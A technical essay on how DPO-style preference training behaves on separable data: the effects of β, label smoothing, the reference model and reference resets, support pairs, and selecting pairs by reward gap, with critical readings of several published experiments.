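
### The smoothing sweep

Xu and colleagues tested label smoothing itself on a different loss, SimPO. It has no reference model, divides each log-probability by the length of the response and subtracts a fixed target from the difference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback for 5,000 steps, with one random seed:

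| Smoothing ε | h* with β = 0.1 | Final gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46 | 1,605 | 35 |
| 0.03 | 35 | 1,264 | 36 |
| 0.05 | 29 | 832 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 455 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 341 | 25 |

The gaps fall as ε rises, as predicted, but they are 21 to 36 times larger than the formula gives. Xu and colleagues, who put the range at 25 to 35, attribute the excess to a smaller β_eff on a larger dataset. In their MATH experiments, however, β_eff rose with dataset size, from β/4.4 with 500 examples to β/1.9 on the full set.

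A mismatch of units is a simpler explanation. SimPO divides by length, so h* is a gap per token. The reported gaps are probably totals over whole responses, since a gap of 832 per token is hardly possible. For responses of 400 tokens, a total of 832 is about 2 per token, far below the limit of 29. If so, the runs stopped long before smoothing could halt the growth.

The ordering of the gaps doesn't show whether the margins grow without bound. Smoothing weakens the push on a pair at every margin m, from σ(−m) to σ(−m) − ε, so larger values of ε would give smaller gaps even far from the limit. Xu and colleagues report that the gap in the run without smoothing passed 500 and was still growing, but this doesn't set that run apart, because the run with ε = 0.01 ended at 1,605.

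Smoothing had little effect on quality. Accuracy on preference pairs stayed between 49% and 52% for all five values of ε. On IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, adding smoothing with ε = 0.05 to SimPO raised the average scores of three models by 0.3, 0.5 and 2.6 points. Adding smoothing to DPO lowered them by 1.0, 0.8 and 1.3 points.

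## What beta and the reference model still do late in training

DPO inherits the coefficient β from RLHF, where it sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. On separable data, β can't keep the policy near the reference model indefinitely, because every log-ratio gap grows without bound. But β still determines how fast the gaps grow and how large they are at a given loss, and the reference model's log-odds remain as a constant term in the policy's log-odds.

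### Unanimous preferences defeat the penalty

Azar and colleagues start from the exact solution of the RLHF problem. For two responses y and y′, the optimal policy satisfies

log[π(y)/π(y′)] = log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] + (r(y) − r(y′))/β.

When y is always preferred to y′, the fitted reward difference is infinite. It remains infinite after dividing by β, so the optimal policy gives y′ zero probability for any β.

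Small samples can also make the fitted gap infinite when opinion is divided, because the sampled judges may all agree. Suppose 80% of people prefer y. The correct reward difference is then log 4, or about 1.39, and the optimal gap at β = 0.1 is 13.9. But three judges all choose y 51% of the time, and with one judge per pair every sample is unanimous.

Azar and colleagues argue that a separate reward model protects RLHF from this problem. Developers usually regularise the reward model, so it underfits and its reward differences stay finite. A reward difference of 5 gives a gap of 5/β, so β works as intended. DPO has no separate reward model, but a DPO run that stops when a pair's margin is 5 also leaves that pair with a gap of 5/β. Early stopping, which Azar and colleagues mention as a standard remedy, can therefore replace the underfitted reward model.

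"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" compares DPO with IPO on bandit problems, which have a few possible responses and no prompt. With two responses, a uniform reference and a unanimous preference, DPO's optimum gives the preferred response a probability of 1 for every β. IPO's optimum gives it a probability of σ(1/(2τ)), where τ is IPO's counterpart of β. This is 0.993 for τ = 0.1, 0.62 for τ = 1 and 0.51 for τ = 10.

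A second test used a lookup table trained on three responses with the preferences A over B, B over C and A over C. Each run lasted 18,000 steps of the Adam optimiser and was repeated with ten random seeds. DPO put all the probability on A for every β tested, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference as τ increased. Minimising the IPO loss at τ = 1 gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 for A, B and C.

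Two other examples are less convincing. One is meant to show that DPO removes a response that never wins, but the dataset printed in the paper contains only "A over B" and "B over A". Response C is in no pair, so its score would never change. The claim is true if C loses at least one comparison and wins none.

The other example has four responses and preference probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1 DPO chooses the first response, which beats the second 99% of the time, while IPO chooses the fourth, which beats each of the others 75% of the time. If all pairs are equally common, DPO's optimum can't explain its choice, because it ranks responses by their expected number of wins, which is 2.25 out of 3 for the fourth response and 1.49 for the first. No preference here is unanimous, so the optimal gaps are finite and β does control them.

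The argument from unanimous preferences is correct, but it describes the optimum and not the path towards it. Take two responses that start out equally likely. By the one-pair growth law, u + log u = β²t + 1 with u = exp(βh), gradient flow needs the following times to push the loser's probability down to 1%:

- 104 for β = 0.1
- 103 for β = 1
- about 9 × 10¹⁷ for β = 10

All three runs have the same limit, but with β = 10 plain gradient descent would never get near it in practice.

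### One path, travelled at different speeds

In the reduction to logistic regression, gradient descent on a log-linear policy's weights with step size η was equivalent to gradient descent on v = β(w − w_ref) with step size ηβ². Under gradient flow, v therefore moves at velocity

dv/dt = β² Σ σ(−v·d_i) d_i.

If time is measured as s = β²t, the factor β² disappears and the equation is the one for β = 1. Runs that start at the reference model therefore all follow the same curve V(s), whatever their β:

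w(t) = w_ref + V(β²t)/β.

β sets the speed at which v moves along the curve, and it divides the resulting change in the weights. Neither effect changes the direction that the curve approaches, so the limit is the max-margin direction for every β.

Two runs with different β at the same point on the curve have the same margins and loss but different policies. A margin of 5 means a gap of 50 at β = 0.1 and a gap of 10 at β = 0.5. The odds between the two responses have therefore shifted by a factor of e⁵⁰ in the first run and e¹⁰, about 22,000, in the second. The first run also takes 25 times as long to reach that margin. For one pair with a difference vector of length 1, the times are about 15,200 and 610.

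At equal times the comparison depends on how long training has lasted. Early on, every pair has a weight near one half, so the gap grows like βt/2 and a smaller β moves the policy less. Late in training the gap is about (1/β) log(β²t), and a smaller β moves it more. For one pair, the gaps are:

| Time t | β = 0.02 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
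| 1,000 | 9.5 | 21.8 | 11.0 |
| 10,000 | 65.3 | 45.7 | 15.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 299 | 92.1 | 24.9 |

The gap at β = 0.1 overtakes the one at β = 0.5 at a time of about 190.

For any fixed training time t, some intermediate β gives the largest gap. Setting the derivative of h with respect to β to zero in the one-pair law gives (u − 1)(log u − 2) = 0, whose relevant solution, log u = 2, is a margin of exactly 2. The best β is then about 2.9/√t, and it produces a gap of about 0.69√t. Because no β produces a larger gap in the same time, limiting training time also limits how far the policy can move.

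A small β also delays the turn towards the max-margin direction. In the programming example with the near miss and the minimum, the angle to that direction at t = 100 is 6.6° for β = 1 but 29.3° for β = 0.1, because the run with β = 0.1 has only reached s = β²t = 1. When β²t is far below 1, the weights have moved along the mean difference vector, and the max-margin limit is a poor predictor of their direction.

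On data with a finite optimum, β determines the end point as well as the speed. If three judges split two to one over a pair that shares no features with any other, the margin converges to log 2, so the gap converges to (log 2)/β, which is 6.9 at β = 0.1 and 1.4 at β = 0.5. Label smoothing also produces a limit proportional to 1/β. In these cases, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference however long training lasts, as intended in the RLHF derivation.

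This explains why β can seem to serve several purposes. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that in practice people tune this KL coefficient for stability and strength of alignment.

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* that a smaller β makes DPO converge faster (they write τ for 1/β). Their theorem gives an upper bound on the smallest gradient during training, and part of this bound shrinks as β falls. But the gradient contains a factor of β, so a small β can make it small even if the model has learned nothing. At a fixed learning rate, the margins grow more slowly when β is smaller.

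### What happens when experimenters vary β

In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Ivan Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, at different values of β. He used LoRA on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, with plain stochastic gradient descent and the same learning rate for every β. The gradient at the first step was proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β, as the formula predicts.

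The table gives some of his results on held-out pairs. He measured each run at the epoch where it ranked those pairs best, according to a loss that doesn't depend on β. The last column is β times the mean gap.

| β | KL from the reference, per token | Mean gap h | Mean margin m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 0.008 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 0.03 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 0.75 |
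| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 3.7 |

The KL column peaks at an intermediate β, as the gap does in the one-pair law. It would fall steadily from top to bottom if β simply controlled the distance from the reference.

The law also fits some of the numbers. If its peak were at β = 0.0025, the gap there would be 2/0.0025 = 800, and it would be 20 times smaller at β = 0.3. Kruzhilov's mean gap is well below 800, but the 95th percentile of his gaps is 708 at the peak and 22 times smaller at β = 0.3. The law fits poorly below the peak. Reducing β from 0.0025 to 0.0005 should divide the gap by 2.5, but it divided the mean gap by 9. This is probably because the gradient of the gap grows as the policy moves, as Kruzhilov describes elsewhere in the paper, so the gap never speeds up in runs where the policy barely moves. The linear theory keeps these gradients fixed.

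Kruzhilov instead explains the peak by assuming that a pair stops moving once β·σ(−βh) falls below some tolerance. This gives a dead zone at small β, where even the first gradient is below the tolerance, and a peak where β is about 4.6 times the tolerance. His formula fits the shape of the curve well after he rescales its height by 0.35. If the peak comes only from limited training time, it should move to a smaller β in longer runs, in proportion to 1/√t, whereas a fixed noise level would keep it in place. A sweep with one training length can't distinguish these two causes, and Kruzhilov deliberately combines noise, learning-rate decay and limited time in his tolerance.

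He also compared pairs of runs with the same product of β and learning rate. In several pairs, the loss curves nearly coincided although the policies were quite different. On UltraFeedback, runs with β = 0.01 and β = 0.02 had validation losses within 0.005 of each other from the first epoch on. Their KL divergences from the reference model differed by a factor of about 3, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where another model judges the answers, differed by about 14 percentage points.

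Under the linear theory, the KL divergence at equal loss should be roughly proportional to 1/β². This is because the change in the weights at equal loss is proportional to 1/β, and for small changes the KL divergence is proportional to the square of that change.

| Model and data | Values of β | Predicted KL ratio | Measured KL ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, UltraFeedback | 0.01 and 0.02 | 4 | 2.9 to 4.1 |
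| Ministral-3B, UltraFeedback | 0.01 and 0.03 | 9 | 6.2 to 8.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, HelpSteer3 | 0.05 and 0.1 | 4 | 10 to 13 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HH-RLHF | 0.005 and 0.015 | 9 | 1.8 to 3.1 |

The prediction is about right for UltraFeedback and wrong for the other two datasets. On HelpSteer3, the KL divergence at β = 0.1 was below 0.01 per token and one estimate was negative, so the ratio is noisy. On HH-RLHF, the KL divergence exceeded 1 per token for both policies, which is too large for a small-change approximation, and their losses did not match closely either. In all four cases, the run with the smaller β was further from the reference at a similar loss. DPO loss is therefore a poor measure of how far a model has moved unless one also knows β.

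Part of β's effect is to scale the learning rate. Dividing the loss by β, as Kruzhilov proposes, removes the factor β from the gradient and leaves the optimum unchanged. Training then starts at the same speed for every β, and the gap at any later time is larger for smaller β. The change is equivalent to dividing the learning rate by β, and his runs with the two losses matched closely after he adjusted the learning rates to compensate.

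As β goes to zero, the divided loss becomes linear and every pair keeps a weight of one half throughout training. The parameters of a log-linear model then follow the sum of the difference vectors and never turn towards the max-margin direction, because that turn requires the weights of easy pairs to shrink, which happens only when β is positive.

With the Adam optimiser, the factor β in the gradient mostly cancels because Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. In Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback runs with AdamW, a variant of Adam, models with β of one millionth or less stayed close to the reference model, while one with β = 0.001 clearly learned. He estimates that the cancellation works throughout the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2.

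### The reference odds stay in the sum

For pair i, let q_i = log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] be the log-odds that the reference model gives the chosen response over the rejected one. The trained policy's log-odds are q_i + h_i, by the definition of the gap.

Late in training, a support pair's margin is about log(β²t/α_i) under gradient flow, where α_i is its coefficient in the hard-margin solution. The policy's log-odds are therefore about

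q_i + (1/β) log(β²t/α_i).

The second term doesn't contain the reference model's probabilities. If the reference changes and the features stay the same, a support pair's final log-odds change by exactly as much as its q_i. The q_i term never disappears during training, but its share of the total shrinks like 1/log t. Suppose two support pairs have the same α and reference log-odds of 10 and −10. When their gaps are 46, the policy's log-odds are 56 and 36. When the gaps are 92, they are 102 and 82, so the difference is still 20.

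A reference from the policy's own log-linear family only shifts the origin to w_ref, but one from outside the family can add an offset of −βq_i to pair i's margin, where q_i is the reference log-odds of y_w over y_l. Like any offset, this acts late in training as a fixed weight on the pair, equal to [π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)]^β, and does not change the limiting direction. At β = 0.1, the weight is 148 if the reference log-odds are 50 and 0.0067 if they are −50. Pairs that the reference ranks correctly receive more weight because the policy's log-odds must exceed the reference's for the margin to be positive.

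In *Continued musing on DPO*, Cho objects to using the same coefficient for both parts of the margin, the policy's log-odds and the reference's. DPO treats two reference models differently if one is far more confident than the other, even when they rank all responses identically. Cho's loss multiplies the policy's log-odds by β and the reference's by a separate coefficient, written κ here. Setting κ = β gives ordinary DPO, and setting κ = 0 removes the reference from the loss.

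The late margin of a support pair is the same for every κ, because offsets do not affect it. Solving for the policy's log-odds gives

(κ/β) q_i + (1/β) log(β²t/α_i).

κ determines how much of the reference model's log-odds remains. With κ = 0 none remains, even if training started from the reference model, because gradient descent eventually removes the effect of the starting point on support pairs. The max-margin direction is the same for every κ.

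Whether to keep the reference in the loss depends on what the loss should reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the reference term essential because without it the loss could reward responses that were already likely before training. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) says the appeal of dropping it is that the training signal then depends on whether the policy itself, which is what users get, ranks the two responses correctly. On separable data, policies trained with either loss rank every pair correctly in the limit, so the choice matters mainly for runs that stop earlier.

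### When the reference prefers the rejected response

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study pairs with negative q_i, where a policy can have a positive margin and still prefer the rejected response. They call the set of such policies an undesirable solution space and argue that DPO can become trapped there because its gradient fades.

Yang and colleagues present this as a hidden assumption in DPO's derivation, that the optimal RLHF policy prefers the chosen response. The condition is q_i > −Δr/β, where q_i is the reference log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one and Δr is the true reward difference. If Δr = 2 and β = 0.1, it fails for every pair with reference log-odds of −20 or lower. But the derivation doesn't need this condition. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only Δr, which equals β times the change in log-odds from the reference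 to the optimal policy, whichever response that policy prefers. When the condition fails, the RLHF optimum also prefers the rejected response, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Fitting the preferences therefore does not guarantee a policy that agrees with them.

At the start of a normal run, every margin is zero and every weight is one half, whatever the value of q_i. Their further claim that the gradient is small when the reference strongly prefers the rejected response is therefore not true at that point. A negative q_i means the margin must grow more before the policy ranks the preferred response higher, and the gradient shrinks as the margin grows because the margin counts only the change from the reference. In the separable linear model, this shrinking can delay the change of ranking enormously but never prevents it.

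In the earlier example with reference log-odds of −100, the policy changes its ranking when the gap reaches 100. For one pair under gradient flow, the time this takes depends strongly on β:

| β | Margin when the ranking changes | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 27,000 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 21,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.2 million |
| 0.5 | 50 | 2 × 10²² |

The run with a margin of 2 is again the fastest. At β = 0.1, the ranking takes about 145 times as long to change as the margin takes to reach 5, by which point the loss is below 0.01. At β = 0.5, the ranking would never change in practice. A large β therefore preserves the reference model's preferences, including the wrong ones, in any real run.

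Cho reaches a related conclusion by replacing the logistic loss with a hinge loss, which is zero once the policy's log-odds match the reference's, so a policy that starts at the reference has nothing to learn. The original DPO loss begins at log 2, with every pair at half its maximum weight, and not close to zero as Cho says. The hinge loss is a good approximation only for very large β, since the DPO loss divided by β approaches a hinge as β goes to infinity.

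### Where the reference keeps its full effect

In a normal DPO run, the reference model supplies fixed log-probabilities to the loss and is also the starting point of training. Its role as the starting point has the more lasting effect.

Gradient descent leaves the component of a log-linear policy's weights that is perpendicular to all the difference vectors at its starting value, however long training runs. In a lookup-table policy, for example, a response that appears in no pair keeps its original score, so any two such responses to the same prompt keep their original odds relative to each other. Their total probability can still fall to almost zero as other scores rise.

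The loss alone would not determine these probabilities. Azar and colleagues give an example for IPO with three responses, of which the data compare only two. The loss fixes the ratio between those two but not the third's probability, so infinitely many policies are optimal. A lookup table that starts from the uniform reference reaches only one of them. If the fitted gap is 2, the score of one compared response rises by 1 and the other's falls by 1, which gives the three responses probabilities of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. A different starting point would give the third response a different probability, even with the same reference in the loss.

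In the linearised model of a neural network, the starting point also determines the features, since Sasaki and Sato's vectors Φ_i come from gradients at that point. Another checkpoint would give different vectors, and so a different max-margin direction and possibly different support pairs. The reference therefore defines the problem that the limit solves, so its influence on the limit is more than a bounded correction.

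The reference model matters in every finite run, because the constant q_i becomes negligible only when the gaps are much larger. At the peak of Kruzhilov's sweep, the median gap on held-out pairs was 87. Reference log-odds of 50 or 100 in either direction are not negligible compared with 87, and they arise easily when two long responses differ in length.

### Resetting the reference between rounds

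Developers can run DPO in several rounds, using the policy from one round as the reference for the next. Each new reference resets every margin in the loss to zero and every pair's weight to one half, so pairs that had almost stopped contributing to the gradient contribute again.

For a log-linear policy trained repeatedly on the same pairs, the result follows from the time change. Each round starts again at the beginning of the curve V and covers the same stretch of it. After K rounds of length T, the total change in the weights is

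K · V(β²T)/β.

The gaps therefore grow in proportion to the number of rounds, not its logarithm. But the direction stops changing after the first round, so further rounds bring it no closer to the max-margin direction.

The programming example shows how much this matters. With β = 0.1, compare one run of length 10,000 with ten rounds of length 1,000:

| Schedule | Gap, near miss | Gap, minimum | Angle to the max-margin direction |
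|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 46 | 60 | 6.6° |
| Ten rounds with resets | 218 | 362 | 13.2° |

For the same total training time, the resets make the gaps about five times larger and leave the direction twice as far from its limit. If the rounds were extremely short, the weights would follow the mean difference vector, at an angle of 36.9°. Theorems about the limit of a single run therefore do not describe repeated short runs with resets, even if the total training time is very long.

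Resetting the reference model also removes the limits that conflicting labels create. Suppose three judges split two to one over a pair and β = 1. Training to convergence doubles the odds in favour of the majority's choice and then stops. After a reset, it doubles them again, so ten rounds multiply the odds by 1,024, although the evidence is still two votes against one. IPO's target gap accumulates in the same way. The penalty limits only the distance moved in each round, not the total distance from the original model.

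In a neural network, a reset also changes the linearised problem. The new round computes its gradient features at the new parameters, so the same preference pairs can have a different max-margin direction in each round. If developers collect new pairs from the updated model, the data change too. In each round the offsets are again zero, and the simple form of the max-margin problem applies to the change made in that round.

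## Which pairs fix the limit, and what happens on held-out data

In a single long run on separable data, only the support pairs determine the direction the parameters approach. Suppose the max-margin solution gives some pair k times the smallest margin. Late in training, that pair's margin is about k log t, so its weight in the gradient falls like t^(−k), while a support pair's weight falls like 1/t. By t = 10,000, a pair with k = 2 has roughly a ten-thousandth of a support pair's weight.

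The total weight that a pair accumulates over the run changes much more slowly. It grows like log t for a support pair and levels off for a pair with k above 1. The other pairs' share of the total therefore tends to zero, but only like 1/log t, and the share of pairs just outside the support set takes very long to become negligible. Leaving constants aside, a pair with k = 1.1 accumulates 7.5 units of weight between t = 1 and t = 1,000,000, while a support pair accumulates 13.8.

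### A bound that is never below the number of pairs

Sasaki and Sato argue that DPO has few support pairs. Their Lemma 2 shows that the number of support pairs, s, is at most λ_max(K)/γ², where K is the matrix of inner products Φ_i·Φ_j between the gradient vectors of all n pairs, λ_max(K) is its largest eigenvalue, and γ is the maximum margin.

To prove the bound, let u be the max-margin direction. Every support pair has u·Φ_i = γ, so summing over the s support pairs gives sγ = u·ΣΦ_i. Since u has length 1, this is at most the length of ΣΦ_i. The square of that length is the sum of the entries of K whose row and column both belong to support pairs, which is at most s·λ_max(K). Hence s²γ² ≤ s·λ_max(K), and dividing by sγ² gives s ≤ λ_max(K)/γ².

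Each step is correct, but the same steps work for all n pairs. Every pair has u·Φ_i ≥ γ, so the sum over the whole dataset has length at least nγ, which gives n ≤ λ_max(K)/γ². The bound is never smaller than the number of pairs, so it can't show that the support set is small. For a dataset of three pairs with vectors (2, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 3), two of which are support pairs, the bound is 20.6/0.8, or about 26.

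This makes the published values hard to interpret. For 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, Sasaki and Sato report ratios of 14.58 for GPT-2 Small and 11.33 for GPT-2 Medium, and conclude that there are at most 14 and 11 support pairs, respectively. They replaced γ with the smallest projection of the Φ_i onto the direction in which training had moved the parameters. But the argument above holds for any unit vector with a positive smallest projection, so both ratios should be at least 100.

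The computation must differ from the definition. Such values could result from dividing K by the number of pairs, or from a negative smallest projection, whose sign is lost when the formula squares it. In the second case, the training direction would not separate the gradient vectors. A valid calculation would have shown that these 100 pairs are separable in the linearised model, but the two reported ratios are not evidence of this.

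General theory doesn't imply a small support set either. Soudry and colleagues prove that almost every dataset has at most as many support vectors as dimensions, which is no restriction when parameters outnumber pairs. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (2020) cites an earlier result that all n random examples become support vectors with high probability once the dimension reaches the order of n log n, if the features vary equally in all directions. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, prove that for independent features the dimension must grow faster than n for this to happen. For 1,000 pairs, n log n is about 6,900, far below GPT-2 Small's 124 million parameters. But the gradients of real responses are far from independent, so these results don't determine how many support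 pairs DPO has.

### How weight concentrates in trained models

Sasaki and Sato also measured concentration directly, by calculating the share of a run's total gradient weight (the sum of the A_i) that went to the top 10% of pairs. If all pairs had equal weight, this share would be 10%. Each run used 1,000 pairs, from HH-RLHF for GPT-2 and from UltraFeedback for the larger models, which they trained in full, without LoRA.

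| Model | Epochs | Share held by the top 10% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1, 100, 1,000 | 10.9%, 28.8%, 39.6% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1, 100, 1,000 | 11.0%, 32.3%, 43.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1, 2, 3 | 11.8%, 41.8%, 52.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1, 2, 3 | 11.2%, 39.9%, 43.8% |

For the larger models, the jump in the share from 12% in the first epoch to 42% in the second looks too big. It would require the top pairs to have received about five times as much weight each in the second epoch as an average pair did in the first. No weight can exceed 1, so the first-epoch average would have to be below 0.2, even though every pair starts at 0.5. Perhaps the values for epoch 1 come from early in that epoch.

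Max-margin theory predicts that weight concentrates, as do many other theories. Any loss that gives easy pairs less weight produces some concentration. IPO's squared loss also produces some, although its limit generally points in a different direction from the max-margin solution. Weight can concentrate even more when no direction separates the data. If a pair appears with both labels and shares no features with the rest, both copies keep a weight of one half throughout training, and their cumulative weights grow like t instead of log t.

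High concentration also doesn't imply few support pairs. In the earlier example with ten pairs and one wrong label, all ten are support pairs, but the wrongly labelled one holds 41% of the weight in the max-margin solution, about the share the top tenth of pairs reached in GPT-2.

A direct test would compare the parameter change with the max-margin solution. Sasaki and Sato avoid solving the max-margin problem, but with 100 pairs it has only 100 unknowns, the coefficients α_i, and a standard solver can find them from K alone. One could then count the positive coefficients and measure the angle between the actual update and the max-margin direction. Until someone does this, the evidence that language models approach that direction remains indirect.

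### Sparse gradient differences

Sasaki and Sato also claim that each vector Φ_i is sparse. In five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, 91% to 95% of the entries of a representative Φ_i were near zero. For supervised fine-tuning, where the vector is the gradient of the chosen response alone, only 4% to 20% of the entries were near zero. They attribute this gap to tokens that both responses share, whose gradients cancel when one response's gradient is subtracted from the other's.

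The gradients cancel exactly over the opening that the two responses share. After the responses diverge, the same word has a different context in each, and so a different gradient. Part of the contrast may also come from the definition of Φ_i, which includes the factor β, while the fine-tuning vector doesn't. At β = 0.1, each entry of Φ_i is a tenth of the gradient difference it represents, so more entries fall below a fixed threshold for "near zero".

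The same factor affects the measure of interference between tasks, which is the inner product of one task's update direction with the mean Φ_i of another. This measure was 11 to 35 times smaller for DPO than for supervised fine-tuning, but β = 0.1 alone would make it 10 times smaller. Adding the helpfulness and harmlessness updates together in GPT-2 Medium gave a more convincing result. Performance on each task fell by about 0.03 with DPO and by 0.10 to 0.11 with supervised fine-tuning.

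Sparse vectors can add up to a dense update. If each Φ_i has 9% of its entries away from zero and the support pairs affect different parameters, eleven pairs together affect nearly all of the network's parameters.

### Which pairs become support pairs

Pairs with short difference vectors are likely to fix the limit. For any unit vector u, the product u·d_i is at most the length of d_i, so the maximum margin can't exceed the length of the shortest difference vector. Two responses that differ in a single word may have nearly the same features, and one such pair can cap the margin for the whole dataset. If the vectors are orthogonal, every pair is a support pair and α_i is 1 divided by the squared length of d_i. Halving a vector's length therefore quadruples its coefficient, which is why the near miss in the programming example got 80% of the weight.

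There is also an exact test, in which we remove one pair, solve the max-margin problem for the rest and check how the solution ranks the missing pair. If it ranks the pair wrongly, that pair must be a support pair in the full dataset, because removing a non-support pair leaves the solution unchanged and the full solution ranks every pair correctly.

Most wrongly labelled pairs are support pairs. If the model would have learned the true order from the rest of the data, a pair with the opposite label must be a support pair. Correctly labelled pairs that are exceptions to the general pattern are also support pairs. The max-margin solution treats both kinds alike because it is computed from the given labels, whether or not they are correct.

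The test also connects the support set to held-out accuracy. Only support pairs can fail it, so the fraction of pairs that the model ranks wrongly when they are left out is at most s/n. If the average held-out error is one third, then on average at least about a third of the pairs must be support pairs. In their merging experiments, Sasaki and Sato report a DPO score of 0.668 on helpfulness for GPT-2. If that is the share of pairs ranked correctly, the error is about a third, and 11 support pairs out of 100 would be surprisingly few.

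Theories of noisy labels often assume a finite optimum, which does not exist for separable data with one label per pair. *ROPO* (2024) shows that if a fraction η of labels are flipped at random, the preference probability at DPO's optimum moves from P to P + (1 − 2P)η. With P = 0.9 and η = 0.2, it falls to 0.74. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) proposes changing the gradient weights according to a known flip rate. In its experiments on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, ordinary DPO got worse when many labels were flipped.

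### Selecting pairs by their reward gap

Training only on hard pairs leaves the limit unchanged if they include every support pair. Discarding hard pairs can change the limit, and the maximum margin then widens or stays the same because fewer pairs constrain it. These facts don't show which limit produces the better model, and experimenters have reached opposite conclusions.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, recommend dropping the hard pairs. They trained on half of the data, measured the DPO loss on the other half and classed pairs with a high loss as hard. Models of different sizes learned pairs in a similar order. For the main comparison, they trained four models for one epoch with β = 0.01. Removing the hardest half of UltraFeedback raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9% to 16% compared with standard DPO.

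They doubt that wrong labels are the main cause, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help. That test is weak, because if fewer than half of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them made the data worse. Their other explanation, that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity, has better support, because the best share of data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion.

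Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite. They computed implicit reward gaps with a model already trained with DPO, then trained a different model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. The table gives the second model's length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | Smallest gaps, 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
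|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Training on the harder pairs beat training on a random tenth of the data by about one point. On Skywork, even the random tenth beat the full dataset, so the gain over the full dataset there comes more from using fewer pairs than from using harder ones.

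Qi and colleagues justify their method on the grounds that a pair with a small positive gap has more weight in the gradient than a pair with a large one. But they compute those gaps with the model that selects the data, and all pairs start with the same weight in the model they then train. Their argument also covers only gaps of zero or more, yet their ranking puts the most negative gaps first, and wrong labels are likely to be concentrated among those pairs.

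*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this danger. A reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the language model's implicit reward was 5.5 higher for the correct answer. Ranking by smallest gap would put such a pair near the top. The paper instead subtracts the absolute implicit gap from the absolute reward-model gap, which gives this pair a below-average score of 0.7. The score is higher for pairs that the reward model clearly separates and the language model doesn't yet.

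Selecting 40% of the data this way raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates of two models, trained mainly with SimPO, by 2.5 and 6.2 points over random selection. Pairs with a small gap probably include both useful hard pairs and mislabelled ones, and telling them apart likely requires a second source of judgement.

### Why held-out loss can rise while accuracy improves

The max-margin direction ranks every training pair correctly, but it will usually get some held-out pairs wrong. Suppose it gives a held-out pair a margin of −c when the smallest training margin is 1. Late in training, the pair's actual margin is about −c log t. The logistic loss is nearly −m for very negative m, so the pair's loss is about c log t. One such pair makes the average held-out loss grow like log t, even though the loss on correctly ranked pairs tends to zero. Held-out accuracy can still improve while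 the loss grows, because accuracy depends only on the direction.

Soudry and colleagues illustrate this with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes:

| Epoch | Length of last-layer weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
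| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell by 3.5 percentage points. All but 0.2 points of that drop came in the first 400 of 4,000 epochs, before the training error reached zero. Soudry and colleagues advise developers to use the validation error, rather than the loss, to decide when to stop, because the loss rises as the weight vector gets longer, even if the classifier is not getting worse.

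That advice doesn't fully carry over to DPO, because a language model generates text from its probabilities. As the weights grow, the log-ratio gap for a wrongly ranked held-out pair becomes about −(c/β) log t. With c = 0.5 and β = 0.1, each tenfold increase in training time multiplies the odds in favour of the worse response by about 100,000. The rising loss then reflects a real change in the model's behaviour, even if the number of wrongly ranked pairs stays the same.

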